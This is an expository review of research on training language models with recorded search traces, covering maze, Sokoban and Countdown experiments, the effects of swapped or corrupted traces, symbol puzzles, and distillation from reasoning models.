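| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Examines the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Lists its only open neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Examines that neighbour |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Lists one way forward |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Lists another with the same total |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Examines (0, 0) |
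| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Lists the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Examines the goal and stops |
| plan 0 2, 0 1, 0 0, 1 0 | Gives the shortest path |

A model trained on answers alone gets only the last row and has to work out the whole path before writing its second square. With the record and a fixed rule for breaking ties, the model can work out each token from the maze and the text so far, without depending on any hidden computation by the program.

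In more than 90% of new mazes, the models trained on recorded searches wrote traces thousands of tokens long without a wrong token. When Lehnert and colleagues used 100,000 training mazes or fewer, models trained only on answers did much worse, while even the smallest model trained on traces did relatively well. With enough mazes, the answer-only models caught up with the weakest trace model. Training on traces thus reduced the number of examples a model needed, in some comparisons by a factor of ten. But traces also made each example 10 to 100 times longer, so the advantage per token of training text may be small or absent.

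The difference was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make a solution impossible. The table gives results for 200 new puzzles.

| Model size and training text | Solved | Solved with an optimal plan |
|---|---|---|
| 45 million parameters, answers | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| 45 million parameters, traces and answers | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| 175 million parameters, answers | 95.7% | 90.0% |
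| 175 million parameters, traces and answers | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| 757 million parameters, answers | 96.5% | 92.2% |

At 175 million parameters, the traces helped the model find optimal plans more often but did not help it solve more puzzles. A model trained only on answers can evidently do well at Sokoban, at least on puzzles like those in its training data.

### Failed attempts in Countdown

Recorded searches help more in Countdown. One puzzle from Gandhi and colleagues is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The clean solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18. Their example of a recorded search tries 31 operations before reaching a different solution, in which 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

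Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 searches for solutions to number puzzles, using twelve strategies. Some strategies followed one line of calculation as far as it would go, while others developed several in parallel. To choose among options, the programs compared the sum of the remaining numbers with either the target or its factors. Only 57% of the searches found a solution. The researchers trained one model with 250 million parameters on these records and another of the same size on 500,000 correct solutions that left out the search. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on search records solved 51.27% of puzzles and the other solved 25.73%, although the first had seen fewer correct solutions.

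This comparison gives recorded search an advantage, because a model that writes a clean solution gets one attempt, while a model that writes out its search can make many attempts in one trace and succeeds if the right path appears anywhere in it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more attempts rather than better choices. A stricter test would let the first model produce many solutions and check each of them.

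Even so, the traces were mostly sound. The model made errors in exploring states only 0.8% of the time and made about two arithmetic errors per trace. Its overlap with the states that each strategy visited ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, where 1 would mean identical sets, so it did not simply reproduce one of the programs. It solved slightly fewer puzzles than the programs did on average, but the programs made no arithmetic errors.

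The records show which option a program tried next but not how it judged the options, so the model had to use examples to learn its own way of choosing. Researchers have corrupted traces to find out whether models rely on the steps they write.

### Learning from its own searches

Both teams then trained their models further on searches the models had generated. Lehnert and colleagues used their smallest Sokoban model to generate 32 attempts at each training puzzle. They kept the shortest attempt that ended in an optimal plan, if it was shorter than the original record, and trained the model on the results. After three rounds, the model found optimal plans for 93.7% of new puzzles, up from 90.8%. When its plan was optimal, its trace was on average 26.8% shorter than A\*'s.

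A\* examines some positions only to make sure that no shorter plan exists. The improved model is not guaranteed to find the shortest plan, and it may have learned which of these positions it can usually skip. If so, further training made it rely less on search and more on heuristics.

Gandhi and colleagues collected 100,000 of the model's successful traces on Countdown training puzzles, trained the model on them and repeated the process. After three rounds, the model solved an additional 5% of the test puzzles. A reinforcement learning method that rewarded correct and short traces gained about 6%. Both versions of the model also made fewer arithmetic errors and reached solutions after visiting fewer states.

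The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training puzzles on which the recorded search had failed, though another of the twelve strategies might have solved many of them. The models also solved about 4% of a harder sample of 10,000 puzzles that none of the strategies could solve, so they could sometimes go beyond all the programs they had copied.

*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) adds a way to use failed searches. The method replaces a step in the model's own trace with one from a known solution, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue from there. Like DAgger, it gives the learner good examples in situations the learner reached itself.

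All these methods require checking the results, so the improvements no longer come from imitation alone. The checks add information that the original records lack, as they do when developers train models on number puzzles with rewards.

### A proof for depth-first search

Saparov and colleagues also trained models on depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck, then goes back to the last node with an unexplored neighbour. On the star graph above, such a search might visit 4, 7, 1, 9, 1, 7, 4, 2, 8 and 5. It can recover from a wrong first move by returning to the centre. Models with three layers could learn this task at every graph size tested, but larger graphs were still harder to learn, and bigger models did not reduce the total computation needed for training.

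*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) describes conditions under which training is certain to succeed. It starts with a two-layer transformer. The first layer lets each token use information about the token before it, so the network can tell which two nodes an edge connects. In the second layer, one attention head gives a high score to unvisited neighbours of the current node, and another gives a lower score to the node from which the search arrived. The model therefore moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise goes back. A single layer could also do this, but on graphs with many edges its size, measured as heads × width × numerical precision, would have to grow with the square of the number of nodes $N$. With two layers, the size only needs to grow in proportion to $N\log N$.

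The proof that a model can learn this behaviour rests on strong assumptions:

- The first layer already works, and so do the parts of the second layer that turn attention into an output. Training only adjusts what the second layer attends to.
- The weights start at small values with a particular pattern.
- All training examples are relabelled versions of one graph, in which the search repeatedly enters a dead end and returns to the same node. Training averages over every possible relabelling.
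- The new graphs can have any arrangement of edges, but must have the same number of nodes.

Under these conditions, idealised training with infinitely small steps brings the probability of an invalid move towards zero for every graph of that size and every stage of the search. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the model eventually ranked a valid move first in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

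Training on one graph shape can teach a procedure that works on all the others, partly because the rule for each move depends only on the current node, its edges and the nodes already visited. But the assumptions also supply much of the procedure in advance. The proof shows that training can complete a nearly finished search algorithm, but it does not show that an ordinary language model will develop one from recorded searches.

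Ordinary depth-first search uses the goal only to decide when to stop. A deeper network can also check, before each move, whether a neighbour leads to the goal within a limited number of steps. For a network with $k\ge 3$ layers, Ma and Sojoudi construct weights that extend this look-ahead to

$$L=1+2^{k-3}$$

steps. Three layers can look two steps ahead, six layers nine steps and ten layers 129. The reason is the same doubling that Saparov and colleagues found in their trained networks, where each layer joins paths that earlier layers have put together. However, Ma and Sojoudi chose these weights by hand and did not show that training would find them. Seeing further ahead also does not guarantee a shorter search overall, because the goal may lie beyond the horizon for most of the way.

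### New goals and larger graphs

Across these experiments, what a model learned depended on whether its training data left it an easier way to predict the text. In the star graphs, the model could use the correct earlier nodes as a shortcut. Saparov and colleagues removed such shortcuts and got a model to learn a general algorithm from answers, but they needed hundreds of millions of specially designed graphs. Recorded searches worked with far fewer examples because each one included intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to discover. All the records came from programs that could already search, and human writing rarely records a search as completely.

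The skill carries over to new goals of the same kind. Gandhi and colleagues found a similar advantage for training on recorded searches when the targets had never occurred as targets in training. In the mazes and graphs, the goal varied between training examples, so the models had to use it. The learned procedures are therefore retargetable in a limited sense, because a model can search for any node or number in the range covered by its training. None of the experiments changed the kind of goal, for example by asking for the longest path or the largest number below the target. A general search procedure could handle such a change with a different test for success, but a model that has only checked whether two numbers are equal might not be able to.

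Larger problems are a more serious obstacle. Saparov and colleagues trained one model only on look-ahead distances up to 12, and it handled 13 and 14 but nothing longer. The algorithm could reach further, but the network often merged smaller sets than it had available, since training never required more. Most of the other results give little evidence about problems larger than those in training. Yang and colleagues tested new mazes of a familiar size, and Lehnert and colleagues gave their models training examples for each maze size. Gandhi and colleagues used four numbers throughout, and Ma and Sojoudi's proof covers a fixed number of nodes. A model trained on recorded searches might still continue correctly on a larger problem if it had room to write, but these experiments do not show this.

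## Copied search steps that are wrong or cannot be followed

If a model carries out the search it writes down, its written steps should be true of the problem it was given, and training it on false steps should make its answers worse. Researchers have tested the first prediction by checking traces line by line, and the second by training models on traces from other problems. A student model can also learn nothing useful from entirely correct traces, as happened with a family of puzzles in which symbols stand for digits.

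### Checking a written search

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters on 30-by-30 mazes. The training texts used the A\* format of Lehnert and colleagues, in which "create" marks a square listed for later and "close" marks a square being examined.

They wrote a checker that reads a model's trace from the start and keeps its own list of squares waiting to be examined. It rejects the trace if a line creates a wall square or one that isn't next to the square just examined, or closes a square that isn't on the list. The trace must also reach the goal, and the final plan must match the route that the recorded steps give. In the small maze from the previous section, a model that wrote "close 1 0" without an earlier "create 1 0" would fail the check even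 if it then gave the shortest path. For the plan itself, any legal route to the goal counts as correct.

A model trained on 500,000 mazes without loops solved 79.9% of new mazes of that kind, and 97.7% of its correct answers came with a valid trace. Another model, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2% of such mazes, and 81.1% of its correct answers came with a valid trace. The original models of Lehnert and colleagues also gave some correct plans after invalid traces.

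In familiar mazes, correct answers usually came with valid traces, but this was less common on larger problems. A model trained on records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens had valid traces for 87.9% of its correct answers in that range. When A\* needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the model solved only 16.2% of the mazes, and just 51.8% of those answers had valid traces. Because one bad line invalidates a whole trace, validity would have fallen even if errors occurred at a constant rate per token, but only to about 78%.

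In about 8% of the first model's responses across all test mazes, every step in the trace was legal but the final plan differed from the route in the trace. The model evidently did not always read its answer off the trace. The length of its traces also followed difficulty only in familiar mazes, where its rank correlation with the length of A\*'s traces was 0.98. In mazes with random walls, the correlation was 0.02. On 100 grids with no maze, which should have been trivial, the model solved five and often wrote until it ran out of room.

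### Traces from the wrong maze

To test whether the content of the steps matters, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces among the training mazes. Each maze kept its correct plan but was paired with the A\* trace of a different maze. Models trained on this data wrote traces that belonged to other mazes, so none passed the check. The table shows how many new mazes these models solved.

| Training mazes | Training text | Mazes of the same kind | Cave-like mazes |
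|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Answers only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct traces and answers | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped traces and answers | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct traces and answers | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped traces and answers | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces must have found their routes through some computation inside the network. They can't have followed the searches they wrote, and they can't have recalled the routes, since the mazes were new. Swapped traces kept their lead in mazes with random walls, 86.8% to 64.9%, when the researchers repeated the training from different initial weights.

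It is less clear why irrelevant traces help so much compared with answers alone. They may help because they give the model thousands more forward passes before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. But unlike dots, a trace from the wrong maze also shows which coordinates belong to neighbouring squares and how distances to a goal change, and both are useful for writing a legal route. Training a model on mazes with dots in place of traces would help separate these explanations.

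Models trained on correct traces may have done worse partly because correct traces are hard to write. Across all test mazes, the model trained on correct traces from mazes with random walls produced malformed text in 31% of cases, compared with 4% for the corresponding model trained on swapped traces. A model that has to fit each step to the maze can make a mistake anywhere in a trace of thousands of tokens. Swapped traces describe some other maze, so the model doesn't have to fit its steps to the one it is given, and an unfamiliar maze is less likely to disrupt its trace.

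Valmeekam and colleagues also tried mixing correct and swapped traces, using 50,000 mazes without loops. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. It was higher when all the traces were correct or all were swapped. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness.

However, the dip may also mean that models use correct traces when they can. A model trained only on correct traces can learn to read the route from them, and one trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to ignore them. A model trained on a mixture has to learn both and work out which applies. If so, the model trained on correct traces relies on its steps, even though another model can do without them. Changing a step while a trained model is writing would test this more directly than changing the training data.

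A larger model already trained on general text gave a different result. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 mazes without loops. On new mazes of the same kind, it solved 99.7% after training on answers alone, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On mazes with longer corridors, the figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. Swapped traces therefore gave no advantage over answers alone, while correct traces helped considerably on longer corridors. On cave-like mazes, however, the model trained on answers alone did best. The researchers consider these results largely consistent with their main experiment, but swapped traces look helpful only when compared with the model before fine-tuning, which solved 1.3% of the mazes without loops.

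### School maths with true and false steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows more clearly when the steps matter. It used computer-generated word problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of organs in each manatee. A program can check whether each step uses the right quantities and calculates correctly. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on problems that needed up to 15 operations.

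A model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of such problems correctly, but mostly because many were short. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only 20% of those with 15, compared with 99% for a model trained on correct traces. With 20 or more operations, it did little better than always answering zero, which would have been right about 15% of the time, while the model trained on correct traces still solved between 58% and 83%.

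The limit on serial steps in a single forward pass would explain this pattern. Irrelevant tokens allow more parallel computation, but the next pass can build on an intermediate result only if it is correct. A few operations may fit into one pass, but 15 that depend on each other apparently do not. Swapped traces might have worked better on mazes because parts of a maze can be explored in parallel, as in the sets of reachable nodes that Saparov and colleagues found in their networks.

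An invalid trace can still contain useful information. On the longest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers from the model trained on correct traces came with invalid traces. Over half of these traces had no errors in form or arithmetic but failed because a step used the wrong quantities. Some of these failures may be harmless, since the checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even when it has the same value as the right one, such as 21. Puduppully and colleagues also shuffled the words in training traces. With 10% shuffling, accuracy stayed about the same although no trace passed the check. With 30%, accuracy on problems with 15 operations fell from 99% to 75%. The researchers say that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

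False steps can also do obvious harm. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted typical mistakes into worked solutions to school word problems and trained a one-billion-parameter model to imitate them. Its accuracy was 43.6% after training on correct examples and 13.8% when every example was corrupted. False steps may not account for the whole drop, because two of the three kinds of corrupted example also had a wrong final answer.

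Subbarao Kambhampati, whose laboratory ran the maze experiments, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models probably perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning. He thinks the trace fills the context with text that makes a good answer more likely, and that its literal meaning may be incidental. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed critical papers from the summer of 2025 and attributed one well-known set of results, from Apple, to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. His explanation does not cover the maze results, which came from models trained from scratch. But the researchers interviewed for the Quanta essay agreed that failures of small models may not carry over to the newest ones.

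### A puzzle that cannot be solved straight through

The traces in the mazes were at least searches that a model could largely learn to write. Some searches seem much harder to copy. In the following small puzzle, each letter stands for a different digit, and two letters together form a two-digit number:

- A ★ B = CB
- B ● C = A
- A ● B = DE

The question is what A ★ C equals, written in letters. To make it easier, suppose we know that ★ means multiplication and ● means addition. D must then be 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17. The first equation has six solutions, from 3 × 5 = 15 to 9 × 5 = 45. If we narrow down each letter separately and keep rechecking the equations until we can't rule out any more digits, A can still be 6, 7 or 9, B can be 4 or 5, and C can be 2, 3 or 4.

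The only way forward from here is to assume something and see where it leads:

- If A is 9, the first equation has to be 9 × 5 = 45. The second works, since 5 + 4 = 9, but 9 + 5 = 14 would make E the same digit as C.
- If A is 7, the first equation has to be 7 × 5 = 35, but 5 + 3 is not 7.
- If A is 6, the equations are 6 × 4 = 24, 4 + 2 = 6 and 6 + 4 = 10, which all work.

So A ★ C is 6 × 2 = 12, or DC. A text can record these three attempts in order, as the Countdown records do. But narrowing down the letters one at a time doesn't lead to the answer. A solution that opened with "A is 6" would leave out the search, as the first line of the windmill proof does.

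*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) concerns a harder version of this puzzle from a competition on the data science site Kaggle. The operands have two digits, the meaning of each operator is hidden, and some puzzles write all their numbers backwards. A puzzle can have about 50 billion combinations of digits and operations. The study's author wrote a search program that solves about 71% of the puzzles. For most of the rest, more than one answer fits the examples. A version that only narrowed down possibilities, without guessing and going back, solved one of 659 puzzles.

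### Correct arithmetic and wrong conclusions

The author turned the program's searches into written traces and trained Nemotron, a model with 30 billion parameters, to imitate them. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. With the same method, the model learned four simpler tasks, including Roman numerals and unit conversion, almost perfectly. For the symbol puzzles, the author tried eleven trace designs and ran full tests on nine, with accuracy between 1% and 7%. The share of traces that hit the length limit varied from 1% to 87% without any clear effect on accuracy, so the limit wasn't the main problem.

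An audit of 7,566 lines from 100 traces found that the copied search often drew conclusions that did not follow from its own arithmetic. Many lines test whether a possible operation fits an equation, then keep or drop it. In the main types of elimination line, the arithmetic was right in 97% to 100% of cases, but the conclusion followed from the numbers on the same line in only 16% to 57%, depending on the type. In one example, the model needed a result ending in 4 and correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, but then concluded that nothing matched and dropped the right operation.

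An overall score for step fidelity would hide this pattern, because the many correct calculations would outweigh a few decisive errors. In the training texts, "none matches" appeared only where it was true, so a model could learn to write it without comparing any numbers, as with "no, go back" in the number puzzles. The training loss fell almost to zero, so it did not reveal the problem. The failure appeared only when the model wrote its own traces, where one wrong elimination can permanently remove the correct solution.

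The model also had trouble keeping track of its search. In one design, it returned to an attempt it had already made in 69% of the traces, even though that attempt was still in the text. One way to avoid this is to have a program keep track of the search. In the Sudoku system of *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the model decides when to go back, and a program removes the failed branch and inserts a short note about what went wrong.

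The author next gave the model the key to some puzzles, showing which digit each symbol stands for, and trained it again. Accuracy rose from 3% to 57%, but with half the key it was only 5%. In the small puzzle above, someone with the key can look up A and C, multiply 6 by 2 and write the result in letters. The model could therefore handle the format and much of the arithmetic once it no longer had to search for the digits.

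The study calls this a causal test of whether a solution can be derived step by step. However, revealing the key also shortens the problem and removes much of the ambiguity that limits even the search program. The test used only 42 puzzles, so 57% is 24 correct answers, but an increase this large is unlikely to be chance.

### Memorising the candidates

The winning team in the competition avoided most of the search. It worked out in advance which digits and operations could produce each pattern of repeated symbols in an equation, then trained the model to memorise the resulting catalogue of 4,205 patterns, each with a short list of candidates. For a new puzzle, the model recalls the candidates for each equation, starts with the equation that has the fewest, and checks those candidates against the other equations.

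In the small puzzle, the catalogue would have an entry listing the six solutions to equations of the form A ★ B = CB. The model would only have to check them against the other two equations, which is a much smaller task than trying every possible value of five letters.

The team scored 92% across the competition's nine tasks, compared with a median of 85% among 4,355 teams. The study's author, who scored about 85%, concludes that imitation can teach memorisation and verification but not search. Yet recalling candidates, testing them and dropping those that fail is still a search in the sense used here, and the author describes the last stage as a small depth-first search. The main difference is that the team generated the candidates beforehand.

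The catalogue also covers only 22 operations on two-digit numbers, so an unfamiliar operation or a three-digit number would require new entries and new training. A general search program would need only a small change to its rules. Memorising candidates therefore works well when the test and training puzzles come from the same generator, as they did here, but there is little reason to expect it to work on new kinds of puzzle.

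### How far the negative result extends

The study's title is broader than its evidence. Lehnert and colleagues and Gandhi and colleagues had already taught models to write useful searches, including searches with dead ends. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) also found that written steps generally improved performance on shortest-path problems in graphs, and that the structure of the steps mattered. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), a model trained on arithmetic traces with explicit backtracking reached 71% accuracy. Its training and evaluation problems had no targets in common, so it could not have relied on solutions to a familiar target.

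The tasks differ in how much work a single line requires. An A\* record already contains the numbers that decide the next step, and in Countdown one calculation shows whether an attempt has reached the target. But in a symbol puzzle, the model may have to rule out many combinations of digits at once to drop an operation. Some of the eleven designs wrote out the evidence for each elimination and still failed, so clearer lines alone weren't enough.

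The amount of training may also matter. The runs on symbol puzzles used about 700 to 3,700 examples each, whereas Gandhi and colleagues used 500,000. Three other models, with 3 to 21 billion parameters, were trained on the same examples, and none solved more than 4% of the puzzles. The low scores are therefore unlikely to be due to a peculiarity of one model, but these runs do not test whether more examples would help. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, solved 5% of the puzzles without special training, within the same limit of 7,680 tokens.

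This single-author preprint reports one training run for each condition, and its adapters changed only a small part of each model. Its code is public, so another team could first repeat the runs with several random seeds. A more informative replication would train all of a model's weights on hundreds of thousands of searches and check the conclusions line by line again. If most eliminations were still wrong, the claim that this kind of search is hard to imitate would be much stronger. If the conclusions became reliable and accuracy approached the program's 71%, the original failure would look like the result of too little training. A further test could use puzzles that need anywhere from one guess to many, to find out where imitation begins to fail.

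## Students trained on the traces of reasoning models

The recorded searches in the last two sections came from programs that solve one kind of puzzle. Reasoning models, which are language models usually trained with rewards to write a long chain of thought before they answer, produce similar records for a much wider range of problems. Their traces include failed attempts, checks and changes of approach. Developers use these traces for *distillation*, in which a student model learns only by imitating a teacher's outputs, even if the teacher learned partly from reward.

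### From copied answers to copied traces

Early student models imitated finished answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on public collections of ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but further tests showed that the students had mostly picked up its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for a student trained on the most data.

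Their knowledge did not improve in the same way. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the largest model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The score rose to 27 when the model instead learned from 6,000 similar questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated. Imitation could teach a narrow task that the training text covered well, but it did not transfer ChatGPT's general ability. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model helps much more than further imitation.

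Students that copied reasoning did much better. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1, along with six smaller students trained on its traces. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for high-school students, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek-V3, a general model from the same company, solved 39.2%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the two largest students outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and coding, and that small models improved more from copying R1 than from receiving the same reward training directly.

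In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model with 32 billion parameters, on only 17,000 of R1's traces. Its AIME score rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, or from 5 to 17 of the 30 problems. On MATH-500, an easier set of competition problems, its score rose from 84.8% to 90.8%. Training an adapter that changed fewer than 5% of the parameters worked about as well as training the whole model.

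The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. A trace can show how to check a calculation, but it rarely supplies the kind of fact needed to answer a question in Natural Questions. The Qwen model was also much stronger to begin with than the models Gudibande and colleagues used.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues is a fairer comparison because the student model stays the same. One copy of the Qwen model was trained on ordinary worked solutions, and another on 4,618 long traces from the reasoning model QwQ. The two kinds of training data differ in the way a clean solution to a number puzzle differs from a full record of solving it. The worked solutions lowered the model's AIME score from 16.7% to 13.3% and its MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%, while the traces raised them to 40.0% and 89.2%. But QwQ is from the same model family as the student, which may also have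 made its traces easier to learn from.

### Damaged traces

To find out which parts of a trace matter, Li and colleagues damaged the QwQ traces in different ways and trained a new student on each version. The table shows the average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
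| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that students learn from the structure of a trace and that the content of its individual steps hardly matters, but the second claim is too strong. If each randomised digit is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, then when 70% of digits are randomised, the right digit still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each wrong one with probability 0.07. A student that learns these probabilities and picks the most likely digit will calculate correctly. Once all the digits are random, the right digit is no more likely than any other, which would explain the sudden collapse. The chess models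 that outplayed the people they imitated also benefited from errors that cancelled out.

This only works if the errors are random and the student can already do arithmetic. Misra and colleagues' small model got much worse when trained on worked solutions with typical mistakes. Traces that end in a wrong answer probably still contain many correct steps, so training on them is a weak test of whether content matters.

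The results for structure are more informative. After training on shuffled traces, a student began over 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Another student, trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, yet its average score was only 53.5%. Long answers full of second thoughts are therefore not enough to improve accuracy. The usual words for second thoughts are not necessary either, since students that never saw them did almost as well as those that did.

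Steps from other problems did the most damage here, whereas A\* traces from the wrong maze had helped small models trained from scratch. Unlike those models, the Qwen model could already reason in writing, so unrelated steps could disrupt that ability. The student may have lost accuracy because jumbled text spoiled its ability to write a coherent solution, in which case the experiment doesn't show that good traces had taught it coherence. A theory of distillation has to explain the roughly ten points that good traces added to what the model could already do.

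### Thinking time in people and models

One possible explanation is that students learn to spend more effort on harder problems. Researchers have compared models with people to test this. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported that the length of a reasoning model's trace predicts how long people take on the same problem. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qı̄ng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether students inherit this pattern. The first idiom in the title refers to someone who tries to copy how the people of Handan walk and forgets how to walk normally.

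They used 448 problems from the earlier study, including subtractions, syllogisms and short stories about everyday situations. A model's effort $C$ on a problem was the number of tokens in its chain of thought. For models that don't mark off their thinking, Hu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and counted the whole response. They then calculated the correlation between effort and human response time $RT$:

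$$r=\operatorname{Corr}(\log C,\ \log RT)$$

A value of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line on these logarithmic scales, and a value of 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

| Models | Average accuracy | Correlation with human times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.2% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.56 |
| Six students of R1 | 90.0% | 0.34 |
| Chat versions of the students' base models | 85.7% | 0.53 |

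The students were more accurate than the chat models, but their effort matched human response times less well. The largest student was an extreme case, answering 96.4% of the problems correctly, almost as many as R1. In a second analysis, done separately within each type of task, the correlation between its effort and human response times was 0.06, compared with 0.52 for R1 and 0.33 for the student's own chat version.

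Hu and colleagues suggest that students simply multiply the length of their earlier answers by about 2.44, however hard the problem is. That can't explain the lower correlation, because

$$\log(2.44\,C)=\log 2.44+\log C$$

and adding the same number to every value leaves a correlation unchanged. The factor comes from comparing the average number of tokens per correct answer in six pairs of models, which says nothing about how length varies from one problem to the next. The correlation can only have fallen because different problems now received the longer traces. A student might, for example, double-check some easy subtractions and not others.

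The comparison has other weaknesses. The token count includes the final answer for the chat models but not for the students. Hu and colleagues compared the students with instruction-tuned models rather than base models, so some of the difference may come from instruction tuning. Many of the problems were also easy. The students answered about 98% of the arithmetic questions correctly, so those questions are a weak test of whether their effort rises with difficulty.

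The student that Li and colleagues trained on QwQ's traces wrote more on harder material. Its answers averaged 3,972 tokens on MATH-500 and 15,902 on the AIME, compared with 684 and 825 for the original model, an increase of about six times on the easier set and 19 times on the harder one. However, this compares whole benchmarks, not problems that look equally hard, so the student may simply have responded to the style of AIME questions.

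Even a high correlation between trace length and human response times shows only that problems that take people longer also tend to produce longer traces. Both could depend on the size of the problem, since a syllogism with more premises takes longer to read and more tokens to restate. Two quite different methods of subtraction can also both take longer on larger numbers. A low correlation is not evidence that a model doesn't search, since a chess program may search longest in a position where a person sees the right move at once.

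Critics of the original study have published objections, and *Reasoning traces need not be faithful to account for the cost of human thinking* is one published reply. On that view, the length of a trace can predict human effort even if its text doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. If so, the correlation can still be a finding about difficulty, but it can't show whether a model uses the search it writes down.

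*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing the reasoning budget of two models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family left their effort matching human effort about as closely as before. The match therefore seems to depend more on which problems get more effort than on how much a model writes overall. The paper also describes token counts as a coarse measure of computation, since some tokens may require more processing inside the network than others.

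*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) uses problems that require finding a likely explanation. The difficulty of these problems does not follow from their formal structure, so a model has fewer shortcuts for producing a trace of the right length. Reasoning models still matched human effort, and the match improved in all three models tested when they explored several lines of reasoning. This is better evidence that effort reflects the alternatives a solver considers. Running the same test on a teacher model and its students would show whether distillation preserves that connection.

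### Students inherit how often a teacher reconsiders

A student can also lose a habit. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the product of a chemical reaction. The teacher model, Kimi K3, wrote explanations for 40,000 reactions from US patents. The student, Qwen3-8B, already tended to reconsider its reasoning. The researchers counted phrases such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively" before and after training.

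| Text | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens | Traces with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 11.9 | 100% |
| Kimi K3's explanations | 0.23 | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 0.27 | 12.6% |

Before training, a trace of average length contained about 47 such phrases, but afterwards seven out of eight traces had none. Li and colleagues' student changed in the opposite direction. The original Qwen2.5 model used almost no reasoning keywords, while the student used about 10 per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500. The two studies counted different lists of words, but both students came to resemble their training text.

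Aneesh and colleagues warn that Kimi K3's reasoning may not be so direct. The teacher could see the correct product while it wrote, and the prompt asked for a concise explanation under fixed headings. Either could account for the lack of backtracking, and the study does not separate them. The students also copied only the text Kimi K3 returned, not its hidden reasoning, so their training material was closer to textbook solutions than to recorded searches. The phrase count is also a rough measure, and nobody has yet checked it against human judgments of whether a model really backtracked.

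The student's accuracy in chemistry rose from 1.2% to 31.0% even though it lost the habit of backtracking, so its earlier backtracking had been of little use without the necessary knowledge. When the researchers asked the trained student to consider alternatives, its rate of backtracking more than doubled, from 0.27 to 0.66 phrases per 1,000 tokens, but its accuracy did not change significantly.

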